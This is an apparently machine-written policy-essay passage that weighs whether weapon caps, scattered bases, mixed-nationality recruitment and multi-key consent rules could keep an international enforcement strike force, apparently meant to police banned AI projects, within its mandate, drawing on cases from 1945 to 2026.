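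The strikes on Syria stayed narrow by choice. In April 2017, after a nerve gas attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base from which it believed the attack had come. A year later, after another chemical attack, it joined Britain and France in firing 105 missiles at three sites connected with Syria's chemical weapons. Each operation was over in a night. The United States had the means to do more, since its aircraft were already bombing ISIS elsewhere in Syria, and there was no UN mandate to limit the strikes.

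Russia, however, had troops and air defences in the country, and American planners took care not to kill Russians. Fear of a nuclear power seems to have limited the strikes more than any legal text did. Most countries that an enforcement force might strike would have no such protector. The restraint also had a drawback, since the first strike did not end chemical attacks.

Bush's decision to stop in 1991 is the most encouraging of these cases, because he had a victorious army and a UN resolution whose wording could have been stretched to justify going further. In *A World Transformed* (1998), he and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, explained that marching on Baghdad would have exceeded the UN's mandate and broken up the coalition. It might also have left the United States occupying a bitterly hostile country. They gave these reasons years later, so it is hard to know how much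 each mattered at the time. But the fear of having to govern Iraq restrains only an army that could end up governing it. In Libya, NATO fought from the air with an occupation ruled out, so its members could help bring down a ruler without taking charge of his country. A force built only to destroy things would always be in the same position, without the fear of an occupation to restrain it.

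## Would a small stock of weapons keep the force to its mandate?

When limited missions stayed limited, it was usually because someone chose not to use weapons they had. A cap on the force's stock would not depend on such restraint, since the force would have no weapons beyond the cap.

The best argument for a cap is how quickly a war uses up weapons. In the first 13 days of the 2026 campaign against Iran, American forces struck about 6,000 targets, according to U.S. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). At that rate of about 460 a day, a force with 28 weapons would run out in an hour and a half if it used one on each target. *B-2s flew 36-hour mission to target Iranian Revolutionary Guard meeting* (Noury, 2026) reported that the Americans had struck more than 13,000 sites by the sixth week. Even that did not settle the war. So a force with enough weapons for a few illegal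 sites could not fight a war or subdue a country.

With a capped stock of weapons, the force could still destroy any target up to its maximum difficulty *D*, but only a few of them. Supporters of a cap think this restriction is enough.

### Conant, Stassen and 25 atomic bombs

James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior figure in the American atomic bomb project, sketched an international nuclear force in May 1944, more than a year before the first bomb test. Musto describes the handwritten notes, which Conant kept private. An international commission would hold a nuclear arsenal in Canada, with an air force and 10,000 men pledged to prevent its seizure. The commission could use the bombs against a country that obstructed its work or tried to build its own. If a member tried to take over the arsenal, the guards could bomb that member, even the United States or Canada.

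In an October 1945 letter to Grenville Clark, a campaigner for world government, Conant called the atomic bomb "obviously an ideal weapon" for an international force, but he was now more worried that an ideology or a leader might capture the small group in charge of it. He would want to be sure that the force "only had enough bombs to destroy a few cities". A small stock would limit the damage a captured force could do, but it would do less to limit the force's power to threaten, because any city in the world could be one of the few.

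A month later Harold Stassen, a naval captain and former governor of Minnesota, proposed a specific number, 25 atomic bombs. Stassen had helped to negotiate the UN Charter that spring and hoped to become president. On 8 November 1945 he told 3,000 dinner guests in New York that the Security Council should have an air force of five bomber squadrons and ten fighter squadrons. The United States would give each bomber squadron five of the bombs, and the squadrons would operate from five bases around the world. Volunteers from the member states would serve in the force, with no more than a fifth from any one nation. A tax on international travel would pay for it.

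Production would stop for good once the force had its 25 bombs. Any nation found with an atomic bomb would be guilty of "a crime against mankind", and a commission of scientists would inspect every country, including the United States. Time noted that Stassen had not taken the Soviet Union into account.

Newspapers praised the plan for being so specific. Its 25 bombs were few only by later standards, and they would have been the only atomic bombs in the world if every government had obeyed the ban.

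Harold Urey, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who had worked on the bomb, attacked the idea of a UN atomic force a few weeks before Stassen's speech. He asked whether people would not fear that "some Hitler" might gain control of it and quickly subjugate the world. He also thought such a force would be bad at enforcement, because if the US government secretly built bombs, an atomic strike on the factories would kill a great many innocent Americans and unite the country against the UN. Urey wanted a total ban, and told senators he would rather have police with sidearms arrest him for making bombs than have UN planes threaten his whole city. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had also worked on the bomb, testified that a weapon designed for destroying cities "is not a police weapon".

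George Fielding Eliot, a military commentator, was more concerned about who would serve in the force. He estimated that it would have about 5,000 men, with "the power of life or death for all of us". Such a unit would need intense training and a strong belief in its commanders, who "would be the real masters of our future". His objection would apply equally to a stock of ten bombs or 25.

Stassen answered Urey in New York in December. He argued that under a total ban, even a small nation that cheated and obtained atomic bombs could demand submission from the major powers. This is a good argument for having an enforcement force, but it is also a reason not to trust a small stock. If a small nation could make the major powers submit with a few bombs, a general who had seized 25 could do the same.

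A US government committee came close to the opposite conclusion that same month. It thought atomic bombs were "entirely too destructive" to use against small states, or even to have much value as a threat against them. Both views could be right, because whether a threat is believable depends on who makes it. A usurper might bomb a city over a trade dispute, but a divided Security Council probably would not, and everyone would know that. Horror at using atomic weapons therefore gives some protection against mandate drift but little against capture.

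Conventional penetrators largely address Urey and Szilard's concern, since they can destroy a laboratory without destroying the city around it. But this also makes them easier to use, and therefore easier to threaten with.

### How far would 28 penetrators go?

In the June 2025 raid on Iran, American bombers dropped 14 penetrators on two buried sites, an average of seven each. As a rough estimate, if every site needs seven, a stock of 28 is enough for four sites, and a violator with five sites keeps one.

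Fordow took twelve penetrators and Natanz only two, so the average hides a large difference. Parchin, an Iranian military complex, may be an intermediate case. In March 2026, satellite images showed three large impact points in a neat row on a hardened building there. Trevithick and Altman (2026) asked in *Did B-2s Just Drop GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrators* whether penetrators had made them, and the table includes Parchin on the assumption that they had.

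| Penetrators per site | Example | Sites that 28 can destroy | Sites a violator needs to keep one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Fordow | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | Average for June 2025 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | Parchin, if those were penetrators | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | Natanz | 14 | 15 |

These figures assume that every bomb works, that the force knows where every site is, and that it keeps nothing in reserve. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the force can destroy fewer sites. If a quarter of the bombs fail, hitting a site with seven working bombs takes between nine and ten on average, so 28 bombs cover only three sites. If the force keeps half its stock to deter the next violator, it can attack only two. A violator could also hide its laboratory in one of eight identical tunnels and leave the rest empty, and a force that can destroy four tunnels would then have only an even chance of hitting the right one.

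A violator still has to pay for the extra sites. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a site costs 4 to build, and that the project is worth 50 to its owner if at least one site survives. At seven penetrators per site, a stock of 28 can destroy four sites, so the owner can build five for 20 and come out 30 ahead. To make the project unprofitable, the force must be able to destroy twelve sites, which takes 84 penetrators, because the owner would then need thirteen sites at a cost of 52. If the project were worth only 10, a stock of 14 would be enough, because the owner would need three sites at a cost of 12.

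The real number may be lower, since five secret sites are harder to hide than one, and an AI project may not have enough chips to equip five. But the right size for the stock depends on how much the most determined violator is willing to spend, which nobody can know when writing the treaty. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, set an even more open-ended standard in a 1956 disarmament draft, which proposed that the Security Council eventually have enough atomic weapons to "overbalance" any that a nation might have secretly kept. Under that rule, each new suspicion about hidden bombs would be a reason to enlarge the force.

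### Why a threat needs fewer weapons than a war

The 28 penetrators that fail against a violator with five laboratories could destroy nine command bunkers in a capital, at three per bunker. They could also wreck much of the city's power supply, although ordinary bombs would do that more cheaply.

The United States has already used this weapon against military leaders as well as nuclear facilities. Less than ten months after the Fordow raid, B-2s flew from Missouri and bombed an underground compound where commanders of Iran's Revolutionary Guard had gathered, a US official told Noury. Army Recognition's *U.S. B-2 Bombers Hit Underground IRGC Command Bunker in Tehran* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the bombs were the same penetrators used at Fordow. Within days, President Trump also threatened Iran's bridges and power plants.

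Reducing the stock does not reduce this kind of power in proportion, because a coercer would threaten the most valuable targets first. Suppose a government has seven buried installations, worth 40, 30, 10, 5, 5, 5 and 5 to it, and each would take seven penetrators to destroy. With 28 penetrators, a coercer could threaten the four most valuable, worth 85 in total. With 14 it could threaten 70, and with seven it could threaten 40. Cutting the stock by three-quarters would therefore leave nearly half of the threat. If the installations were all worth the same, the threat would shrink in step with the stock, but governments usually care far more about a few places than about the rest.

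A successful threat also does not use up any bombs, so the force could use the same 28 penetrators to threaten one government in March and another in April.

Governments could try to exhaust the stock by resisting together. Suppose twenty of them refuse a demand that would make each lose 10 if they complied, and the force has enough weapons to strike four of them, picked at random. Each government struck loses 30. The chance of being struck is one in five, so refusing means an average loss of 6, and every government does better on average by refusing than by complying. But the force could announce that it will strike the first four to refuse. No government would then want to refuse first, and the alliance might never form.

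The cap matters much more once a threat has failed. After four strikes the force in this example has no penetrators left, and a government that can withstand the damage has outlasted it. This protects a large country such as Iran, which kept fighting after 13,000 strikes. It protects a small state with one port and one power station much less, because the force could destroy both without coming near its limit. The cap also weakens enforcement in hard cases such as a deep tunnel that the force has to close again every few months.

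A cap on one weapon also doesn't limit the others. When B-2s attacked Iran's underground missile caves in 2026, they more likely used common 2,000-pound bunker-busters than the big penetrators, partly because there are so few of the big ones, according to The War Zone's *B-2 Spirits Join Iran Air War, Pummel Underground Missile Caves*. Stassen's plan similarly set a number for atomic bombs but not for the ordinary bombs that its fifteen squadrons could have carried.

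### Who refills the stock?

A force that uses its weapons will need more, and whoever supplies them decides whether the cap holds. Under Stassen's plan nobody would have supplied them, because production was to be outlawed. A force that dropped five of its 25 bombs would have had 20 left, and fewer after every later strike. The alternative was for someone to reopen the factories, presumably the United States, the only country that knew how to make the bombs. The Washington Post saw no reason to believe that other countries would be satisfied with that arrangement.

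The American penetrator bombs show how long rebuilding a stock can take today. Within six weeks of the June 2025 raid, the Pentagon asked to move $123 million in its budget to replace the 14 bombs used, according to The War Zone's *Pentagon Moves To Replace Weapons It Used In Operation Midnight Hammer*. That is about $8.8 million each if the sum covered nothing else. In February 2026 the Air Force gave Boeing a contract worth more than $100 million without competition (Losey, 2026, *US Air Force buying more bunker-buster bombs after Iran nuclear strikes*). The first tail kits, the rear sections that steer the bombs, were due in January 2028, two and a half years after the raid. Boeing was to finish the work between September 2028 and May 2030, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Contracts for Feb. 24, 2026* (2026).

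The years needed to get more bombs might deter a council or commander from breaking the cap, because other governments could react in the meantime. The price would not be an obstacle for a large military, since raising a stock from 28 to 84 at $8.8 million per bomb would cost less than $500 million.

The delay depends on who owns the designs. The maker of the tail kit has owned its design from the start. In August 2025 the US government asked to buy the rights to the weapon's designs, and the company refused, according to an Air Force document quoted in Trevithick (2026), *New GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator Parts Reverse Engineered From ATACMS Ballistic Missile*. The Air Force estimated that designing and certifying a new kit would take five years. An international force that bought its penetrators from Boeing would be in an even weaker position than the Air Force. The US government could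 block sales and let the force's stock run down, or raise the cap by approving more.

Such bottlenecks can also disappear. According to the same document, government engineers copied another critical part in August 2025 using technology from an army missile, which saved four years of design work. Only two American firms made the steel casings in mid-2026, but the Air Force planned to award up to four contracts to expand output, according to Shephard's *US Air Force seeks additional suppliers of bunker bomb warheads*.

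The extra casings are partly for a new penetrator that will replace the current one. If three of the new bombs could do the job of seven old ones, a stock of 28 would cover nine sites instead of four, though the official number of bombs would stay the same.

Refilling the stock is also a convenient time to ask for more weapons. The raid used 14 bombs, but the February contract covers 27 tail kits and 15 other components, according to HigherGov's copy of the federal record, *FA868126CB001* (2026). Some of the kits may be spares or upgrades for older bombs, so the order doesn't prove that the stock will grow. *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* (Park, 2026) describes a wider pattern after the 2026 war, in which American stocks of key munitions must first return to their pre-war levels and then reach the higher levels that war planners want.

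An international council might well do the same. Suppose its force destroys four illegal laboratories and runs out of penetrators, while inspectors confirm that a fifth is still working. The council would be under great pressure to buy more, and its mandate would allow the purchase. It would also have good reason to prepare for six sites, since one violator had already built five. This would be a form of mandate drift, because the force's ability to do other things would keep growing even though its legal task stayed the same.

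### Where a cap does help

A cap on the stock is more durable if the people who order strikes cannot also acquire weapons. A separate body, with different members and its own budget, could own the designs and the factory, and replace weapons only after investigating how the force had used the last ones. This would be especially useful if someone captured the force. A general who seized the bases would get 28 penetrators but could not make more. He could still do terrible damage with them, and his threats might work for years if he rarely had to carry them out.

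Other governments also have to be able to check the number. Penetrators are six metres long, so inspectors could count them fairly easily at a few declared bases. Governments are much more secretive about their own stocks. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon to Restock Massive Ordinance Penetrator Bombs Dropped by B-2s on Iran* (2026) reports that the Air Force blacked out the quantity it was buying, and that nobody outside knows how many it has left. Yet the contract record showed the number of tail kits, so even a secret stock can be partly known. A treaty would work better if it counted the main parts as well as finished bombs. Otherwise a force could keep to its limit of 28 while storing casings and tail kits for 28 more.

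Public counting has a drawback. A violator who knows that the force has 28 penetrators, and that a site like his takes seven, can build five sites, one more than the force can destroy. Keeping the number secret would make it harder for him to know how many to build, but innocent governments couldn't tell whether the force had doubled its stock. Inspectors could instead confirm that the stock was below the limit without giving the number, but the violator could still plan for the maximum.

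A cap also works better on weapons that are of little use against targets outside the force's mandate. Penetrators fit that description better than atomic bombs do, but the strike on the Revolutionary Guard's compound shows that they don't fit it well. Buried laboratories are among the few targets that require penetrators, so a cap on penetrators alone would limit lawful strikes on hidden sites most and unlawful strikes on power stations hardly at all. To restrict the unlawful strikes, a treaty would also have to limit ordinary bombs, cruise missiles and aircraft, but a force needs many of those to get its penetrators past a country's air defences.

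## Would scattering the force across many countries keep it to its mandate?

A cap on weapons limits how many anyone can steal, but it doesn't make them harder to steal. If the force keeps all 28 of its penetrators at one airfield, whoever seizes the airfield gets all of them. Designers since Stassen, who wanted five bases around the world, have therefore proposed spreading the weapons across several countries and recruiting the crews from many more.

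A country that hosts a base might send in its army and keep the weapons, or the force's own commanders might stop obeying the council that employs them. Both are forms of capture, but a measure that helps against one can make the other worse.

### The Clark–Sohn peace force

The most detailed design is in *World Peace Through World Law* (1958), by Grenville Clark, the campaigner Conant wrote to in 1945, and Louis Sohn, a Harvard law professor. According to The Harvard Crimson's *U.N. Police Force With Atom Power Favored by Sohn*, Sohn thought a disarmed world would need a strong police force because inspectors could control future weapons production but couldn't "inspect the past". A country might have hidden some old bombs. Under the plan, countries would disarm over ten years until only a UN peace force had military weapons, as Baratta explains in *The Clark-Sohn Plan*.

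*Peace* (Van Slyck, 1963), a guide for discussion groups, summarises how the force would work. It would have at least 200,000 full-time soldiers and a reserve of 600,000 to 1.2 million. All would join as individual volunteers, mostly from small countries, and no country could supply more than 3% of the whole force, of any branch or of the officers. The five members of the military command would come from smaller powers and answer to a civilian council, which would answer to a reformed General Assembly.

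The force would start with weapons from disbanded national armies and later make its own. Nuclear weapons would stay in reserve in case a country brought out a hidden arsenal during a crisis. The book gives custody of the reserve to a separate UN nuclear authority, so the force's commanders could not take the weapons on their own.

The force could not have bases in the twelve most populous countries, which then ranged from China to Italy. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* (1965), a sceptical study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, adds that the main bases would be on "easily defensible islands or peninsulas". Sohn later suggested Trinidad, Madeira, Iceland, Malta, Cyprus, Zanzibar and Ceylon.

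Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020) update the plan in *Completing the Collective Security Mechanism of the Charter*. They would divide the world into 11 to 20 regions and put 5% to 10% of the full-time troops, weapons stocks and arms factories in each, so that nobody would gain much by seizing what was nearby. No unit of more than a hundred people could come from a single country.

| Design | Largest share from one country | Fewest countries that could fill the force | Bases | Nuclear weapons |
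|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stassen (1945) | 20% | 5 | Five around the world | 25 bombs |
| Clark and Sohn | 3% | 34 | None in the twelve most populous countries | In reserve |
| Lopez-Claros and colleagues | 5% | 20 | Spread over 11 to 20 regions | None |

### Who can be trusted with a base?

In advice quoted by Musto, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff considered in January 1946 where to keep a UN stock of atomic bombs. The Security Council had "no inviolate territory of its own", so every base would have to be in some country. The Chiefs thought governments would struggle to agree on one nation to hold all the bombs. If several nations held them, each would have "ready-made surprise weapons" on its soil. The Chiefs particularly feared that an unscrupulous power would capture some.

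The Chiefs had a stake in the question, since they hoped the United States would become the bomb's sole trustee. But Urey, who wanted a total ban, had seen much the same difficulty. He expected Americans to object to bases in Europe and Asia, and Europeans and Asians to object to bases in America, and he asked, "What about Africa?"

How much a host could gain depends on the weapon. A country that seized one of Stassen's bomber bases would have had five atomic bombs when no other country was allowed any. If the force had 28 penetrators and kept no more than 10% in any region, a host could seize at most two. Two were enough for the strike on Natanz in 2025, but the host would also need a bomber able to carry them.

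Codes and locks further reduce what a country could gain by seizing the weapons on its territory. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had well over a thousand nuclear warheads on its territory, but Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine gave up the last of the warheads in 1996 in return for fuel, money and security assurances, so even weapons it couldn't fire had some bargaining value.

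Clark and Sohn's islands would be weak hosts, and Malta is unlikely to attack a well-defended base. But a treaty can fix a base's location for decades, during which the host's politics may change. Sohn's list appeared in a book published in 1963. Fighting broke out in Cyprus that December, and revolutionaries overthrew the government of Zanzibar the next month. Political upheaval can also disrupt bases in an established alliance. During the failed coup in Turkey in July 2016, the authorities cut the mains power to Incirlik, an air base where the United States reportedly stores nuclear bombs, and arrested its Turkish commander.

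According to *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force*, Schelling considered the opposite, which was to station the force inside the large industrial countries. Troops already in such a country could reach a suspicious factory without fighting their way in. They would also be surrounded by a much larger army.

That army could help put down a mutiny by the force's commanders, but a host strong enough to do that is generally strong enough to take the base for itself. Stassen seems to have reached a similar view by 1956. His new plan kept each nuclear power's squadron on its own soil, crewed by its own nationals, under a largely nominal commander from a country like Sweden or Austria. Otherwise, he said, people might fear that whoever commanded the force "may become too powerful". The plan limited the commander's power by giving each host nearly complete control of its squadron.

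### More bases make a stronger force

Scattering the bases also makes the force harder to destroy. Stassen counted this as an advantage, saying in December 1945 that it would be "practically impossible for any outlaw to conduct a successful Pearl Harbor" against all the bases at once. In Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960), Schelling also asked whether an international authority's own force "might be subject to surprise attack". A single attack might destroy a force with only one base, so a force meant to deter violators should have several.

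But scattering also keeps a government that fears the force from easily destroying it, and this protection is just as strong when the force has been captured or misused.

Scattering the force also does little to limit whom each unit can hit. The location of a bomber base mattered a great deal in 1945, when American B-29s reached Tokyo from islands about 1,500 miles away and could not have flown much farther with a useful load. In 2025, B-2s refueled in the air and flew from Missouri to Iran, and an intercontinental missile doesn't need tankers. Basing a squadron in Iceland would not reassure Brazilians, because it could threaten Brazil from there.

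Designers could give each region only short-range aircraft, but the force would then have to be very large. If each of twenty regions needed as many aircraft as the June 2025 raid on Iran, which used 125, the whole force would need 2,500, and each regional commander could fight a small war without asking the others. Making the regions pool their aircraft would limit what each commander could do alone, but pooling requires tankers and long-range aircraft, which would let the force's lawful controllers gather all of it against any country they chose.

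### Could the commanders still take over?

Rulers who fear their own officers have often divided their armed forces. *Coup-Proofing* (1999), by the RAND Corporation analyst James Quinlivan, describes how this worked in Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia. Each regime kept a second army beside the regular one, with its own commanders and a separate line to the ruler. Several security agencies watched the soldiers and one another. The second army could be much smaller than the first, as long as it was loyal and close enough to fight plotters at the palace and other key places.

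Scattering bases across countries doesn't by itself create units that can check one another. Twenty garrisons under one chain of command are still one army, and a garrison in Iceland can't stop a mutiny in Malta unless it has the orders and weapons to do so. To copy the regimes Quinlivan describes, designers would have to create rivals within the force. For example, they could put the fighters under a different commander from the bombers, with standing orders to shoot down any bomber that takes off without permission.

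Political scientist Naunihal Singh gives another reason for doubt in *Seizing Power* (2014), which draws on interviews about coups in Ghana and on coup attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2000. Singh treats a coup as a coordination problem. Most officers want to be on the winning side and to avoid fighting other soldiers, so each tries to guess what the rest will do. Plotters rush to the radio station because they will probably win if they can make everyone believe they already have. Senior officers succeed most often, partly because they are well placed to create that belief.

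In a simple example, a base commander hears that the head of the force has dismissed the council. Joining the takeover gains him 5 if it succeeds and loses him 20 if it fails. Staying loyal to the council loses him 10 if the takeover succeeds and nothing if it fails. With a chance of success *p*, joining is worth 25*p* − 20 and staying loyal is worth −10*p*, so he does better to join once *p* is above about 57%, whatever he thinks of the council.

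Extra bases therefore give less protection than they appear to. If each of five commanders independently had a one-in-five chance of joining an attempt, all five would join only once in 3,125 attempts. If they all react to the same broadcast, the chance of all five joining could be closer to one in five.

Distance helps somewhat, because a general can't surround twenty bases with tanks, and loyal officers abroad have time to find out what is going on. But those officers also need a reason to resist. In a 2018 study, the political scientist Erica De Bruin found that rival forces did not deter coup attempts but made them less likely to succeed, mainly because the rivals had an incentive to fight back. Officers in a separate service with its own budget and promotions have that incentive, but officers in the same force who are simply posted to a different island may not.

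Someone planning an ordinary coup has to win over or neutralise most of the country's army, but someone who wants to blackmail a country with the strike force may need only one of the force's bases. If each base has a 1% chance of a mutiny in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mutiny is about 5% with five bases and 18% with twenty.

Each mutineer would get a twentieth of the stock instead of a fifth. This tradeoff is worthwhile for conventional penetrators, because a commander who has one or two of them, and no tankers or escorts, can't do very much, but not for atomic bombs, because a single bomb is enough to threaten a city.

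### What would the soldiers be loyal to?

Mixing nationalities is meant to stop a government from controlling part of the force through its own citizens. Van Slyck recounts that during the UN operation in the Congo in the early 1960s, commanders could not rely on a few of their national units, some of which favoured Patrice Lumumba, the deposed prime minister. Clark and Sohn's 3% ceiling would limit any one country to 6,000 people in a force of 200,000. Their government would find it hard to use them if the force spread them through many units.

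It is less clear what would replace national loyalty. In *National Loyalty, Identity, and the International Soldier* (1963), the British psychiatrist Henry Dicks imagined soldiers with a zeal for peace and suggested the Gurkhas and the French Foreign Legion as possible models, according to *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force*. The latter study rejects both models. It points out that the Legion's senior officers were all French, that it operated in French and that its foreign recruits usually hoped for French nationality. Even with these ties to France, desertion was a constant problem.

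The Legion had recently had a worse problem than desertion. In April 1961 four retired generals tried to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria, and a parachute regiment of the Legion, made up largely of foreigners, seized Algiers for them. De Gaulle appealed to the army in a broadcast. Conscripts heard it on transistor radios, and many refused to follow the rebels. The putsch collapsed within days, and the government disbanded the regiment.

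This fits Singh's account well, since a broadcast changed what soldiers expected one another to do. It is less encouraging about mixed units, because the conscripts who held back were mostly young Frenchmen doing their national service, while the Foreign Legion's soldiers followed their officers. But those officers were French, and their quarrel with de Gaulle was over French politics. Officers from 34 countries might find it harder to agree on a cause or to trust one another with a plot.

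Sohn also proposed putting a committee of five or seven people in command, preferably all from small countries, to guard against what he called "Caesar worship". The 1965 study objects that he gave no evidence that a committee can command an army. Lopez-Claros and colleagues would let soldiers who complete at least two terms of service choose a new country and take its nationality. This would weaken their old governments' hold on them, but it might strengthen their commanders' hold because the offer depends on an honourable discharge.

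These rules would make the force considerably less skilled. Only the United States, Russia and China operate long-range bombers today. Under Clark and Sohn's limits, the three together could supply at most 9% of the force and none of its top commanders, so most of the bomber crews would have to learn the work from the beginning. Lopez-Claros and colleagues expect differences in language and military doctrine to cause serious difficulty at first, and suggest teaching recruits English.

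Mixed forces can work well when nobody fights back. About 3,300 British, Italian, Swedish and Dutch soldiers kept order around a vote in the Saar, on the French–German border, in 1934 and 1935, and never had to use their weapons. Units from different countries would have to understand each other much better to carry out a raid like the one on Fordow.

Stronger precautions against a coup would do more to weaken the force's ability to fight. Caitlin Talmadge argues in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) that Iraq fought badly for much of its war with Iran because Saddam Hussein promoted officers for loyalty, restricted training and kept units from communicating freely. Iraqi units fought better when he relaxed these rules. A strike-anywhere force could hardly operate under them, because its bomber, tanker and fighter crews and its intelligence officers have to practise together, which also gives them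 opportunities to plot.

### When the order is lawful

Scattering and mixed recruitment protect against people who break the force's rules, but do nothing to stop a council that follows the rules and orders the wrong strike. If a majority in Clark and Sohn's assembly voted to bomb a country's ports on a thin pretext, twenty loyal base commanders would carry out the order. This is a large gap, because the limited missions that widened did so mostly through decisions by their lawful controllers.

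Mixed nationality might make such an order easier to carry out. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on their own people, but under a 3% ceiling at least 97% of the force would come from outside any country it bombed. Kings used to hire foreign guards partly for this reason. When a crowd attacked the Tuileries palace in Paris in August 1792, many of the French National Guards joined the attackers, while Louis XVI's Swiss Guards stayed and fought.

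A host government that objected to a strike could close its runway, but a force with twenty bases would fly from another. Designers could make each host's cooperation necessary by keeping the bombers in one country, the penetrators in a second and the tankers in a third. This would restrain a lawful majority as well as a mutinous general. It would also give each of the three governments a veto over every strike, including those needed to enforce the ban.

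## Would requiring several parties' consent to each strike keep it to its mandate?

Keeping the bombers in one country, the penetrators in another and the tankers in a third gives three governments a veto, but it is expensive. A cheaper way to let several parties block a strike is a consent rule, which names *n* parties and forbids any strike unless at least *k* of them agree. Under a three-of-five rule, any three parties can approve a strike or block one. The rule might stop even a lawful order for the wrong strike, because some of the people whose agreement it needs may refuse.

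### Keys, codes and the Thor missiles

For decades, nuclear forces have used physical controls to require more than one person's consent to use a weapon. The simplest is the two-person rule, which forbids anyone to be alone with a weapon. Each person must know the work well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. A coded lock keeps the weapon inert until its crew receives a code that someone else holds, so the crew can't use it on their own.

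These measures mainly protect a government from its own soldiers, whereas a dual-key system protects two governments from each other. Between 1958 and 1963 Britain hosted American Thor missiles, eventually 60, each able to carry a nuclear warhead 1,500 miles. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes the arrangement. The two governments agreed that any launch would be a joint decision. British crews operated the missiles and American officers had custody of the warheads. Launch orders had to come down both countries' chains of command, and an officer from each country had a key. The British key started the launch sequence and the American key armed the warhead.

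The planners first meant to store the warheads away from the missiles, which would have made American custody clear. But getting the missiles ready would then have taken 24 hours with the warheads at the main bases, or 57 hours with them all at one central store, compared with 15 minutes if they were already fitted. British intelligence expected only about 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so in May 1960 the two countries decided to fit the warheads in advance. This worried some Americans. Christian Herter, the US secretary of state, received advice that it was hard to see how the United States had exclusive custody of a warhead on another country's missile when its only real control was one of the keys.

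The American political scientist Peter Feaver, whose book *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) covers civilian control of the American nuclear arsenal, named this problem the "always/never" dilemma. According to War on the Rocks, nuclear weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never launch otherwise. Most measures that help with one make the other harder. Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear accidents, wrote that American commanders "have been asked to do the impossible," in a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*.

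The problem is harder for an enforcement force. Feaver's "never" refers to launches that nobody with authority has ordered. The force's critics also worry about strikes that the proper authority orders for the wrong reasons, which no lock can detect. A consent rule can help only if the key-holders are more likely to approve a justified strike than an unjustified one.

### The arithmetic of five keys

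Suppose five key-holders decide independently, and each approves a justified strike with probability 0.9 and an unjustified one with probability 0.2. The chance that all five approve a justified strike is 0.9⁵, or 59.0%. Under a three-of-five rule, the chance of approval is the sum of the chances that exactly three, four and five approve.

| Keys needed | Justified strikes that go ahead | Unjustified strikes that go ahead |
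|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 67.2% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 26.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 0.03% |

The three-of-five rule looks very good here. A single holder would block 10% of justified strikes and allow 20% of unjustified ones, and the rule makes both errors less likely. Requiring unanimity would almost eliminate unjustified strikes, but it would also block about two in five justified ones.

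The best rule depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose justified and unjustified requests are equally common. Going from three keys to four blocks 7.3 more justified strikes in every hundred, and 5.1 more unjustified ones, so the fourth key is worth adding if an unjustified strike is at least 1.4 times as bad as a missed violation. Going from four keys to five blocks another 32.8 justified strikes but only 0.6 more unjustified ones, so the fifth is worth adding only if an unjustified strike is at least about 51 times as bad. People who think that one missed violation could end human life will therefore want few keys, unless they expect unjustified requests to be far more common than justified ones. A small country with no key and no plans to build anything forbidden will probably want many keys.

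A faction on the council can also improve its chances by proposing more strikes. If it proposes ten unjustified strikes, and the holders consider each one afresh, the chance that at least one is approved is about 45% under a three-of-five rule and 0.3% under unanimity.

These figures assume that the holders decide independently. Suppose three of the five are close allies who always vote together. Under a three-of-five rule, their shared vote decides every strike, so 20% of unjustified strikes go ahead instead of 5.8%, and 90% of justified ones instead of 99.1%.

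Holders who aren't allies can also make the same mistake, because they would probably all be looking at the same satellite pictures. Suppose that in one out of ten unjustified cases the evidence is wrong but convincing, so that each holder approves with probability 0.9, as if the strike were justified. Unanimity then lets through 5.9% of unjustified strikes, nearly 200 times as many as before. Adding holders would help very little with this, but giving some of them their own satellites and analysts might help a lot.

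### The Security Council's five keys

The UN Security Council's voting system is the nearest thing to a worldwide consent rule for military force. A resolution needs nine votes from the 15 members, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto it. A permanent member doesn't block a resolution by abstaining or staying away. The 2011 resolution on Libya passed because the permanent members that didn't support it abstained. In June 1950, the Council could call for help for South Korea because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings over who should hold China's seat.

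Attlee objected to putting atomic bombs under this system because a permanent member could not only shield a small aggressor but also veto action against itself. In the November 1945 memorandum, which Musto quotes, he wrote that the Council would then in effect break up, with "no power remaining which could constitutionally authorize the use of the bomb". He preferred not to specify who could authorise it. Attlee wanted Britain to have its own bombs, so he was not a neutral judge, but the American Joint Chiefs separately reached a similar conclusion, that a UN stock of atomic weapons might be of value if it were not for the veto.

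Attlee was describing a holder who would never approve a justified strike on itself or its friends. Under unanimity, one such holder blocks all of those strikes. Under a three-of-five rule, the other four would still approve about 95% of them. This is one argument for keeping the number of keys but abolishing the veto.

The United States proposed something like this in June 1946, when Bernard Baruch presented *The Baruch Plan* to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. The plan would have created an international authority to own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activities. Baruch wanted swift and certain punishment for violators and said "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The permanent members of the Security Council would have kept their veto on everything else.

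Baruch opposed a veto over punishment because it could cause delay, and "to delay may be to die." But he also estimated that a country that illegally seized one of the authority's plants might need 12 months to produce a bomb, which would give a council time to debate, or perhaps much less if it had prepared in secret. His better argument, which Attlee had already made, was that a guilty permanent member would never vote to punish itself.

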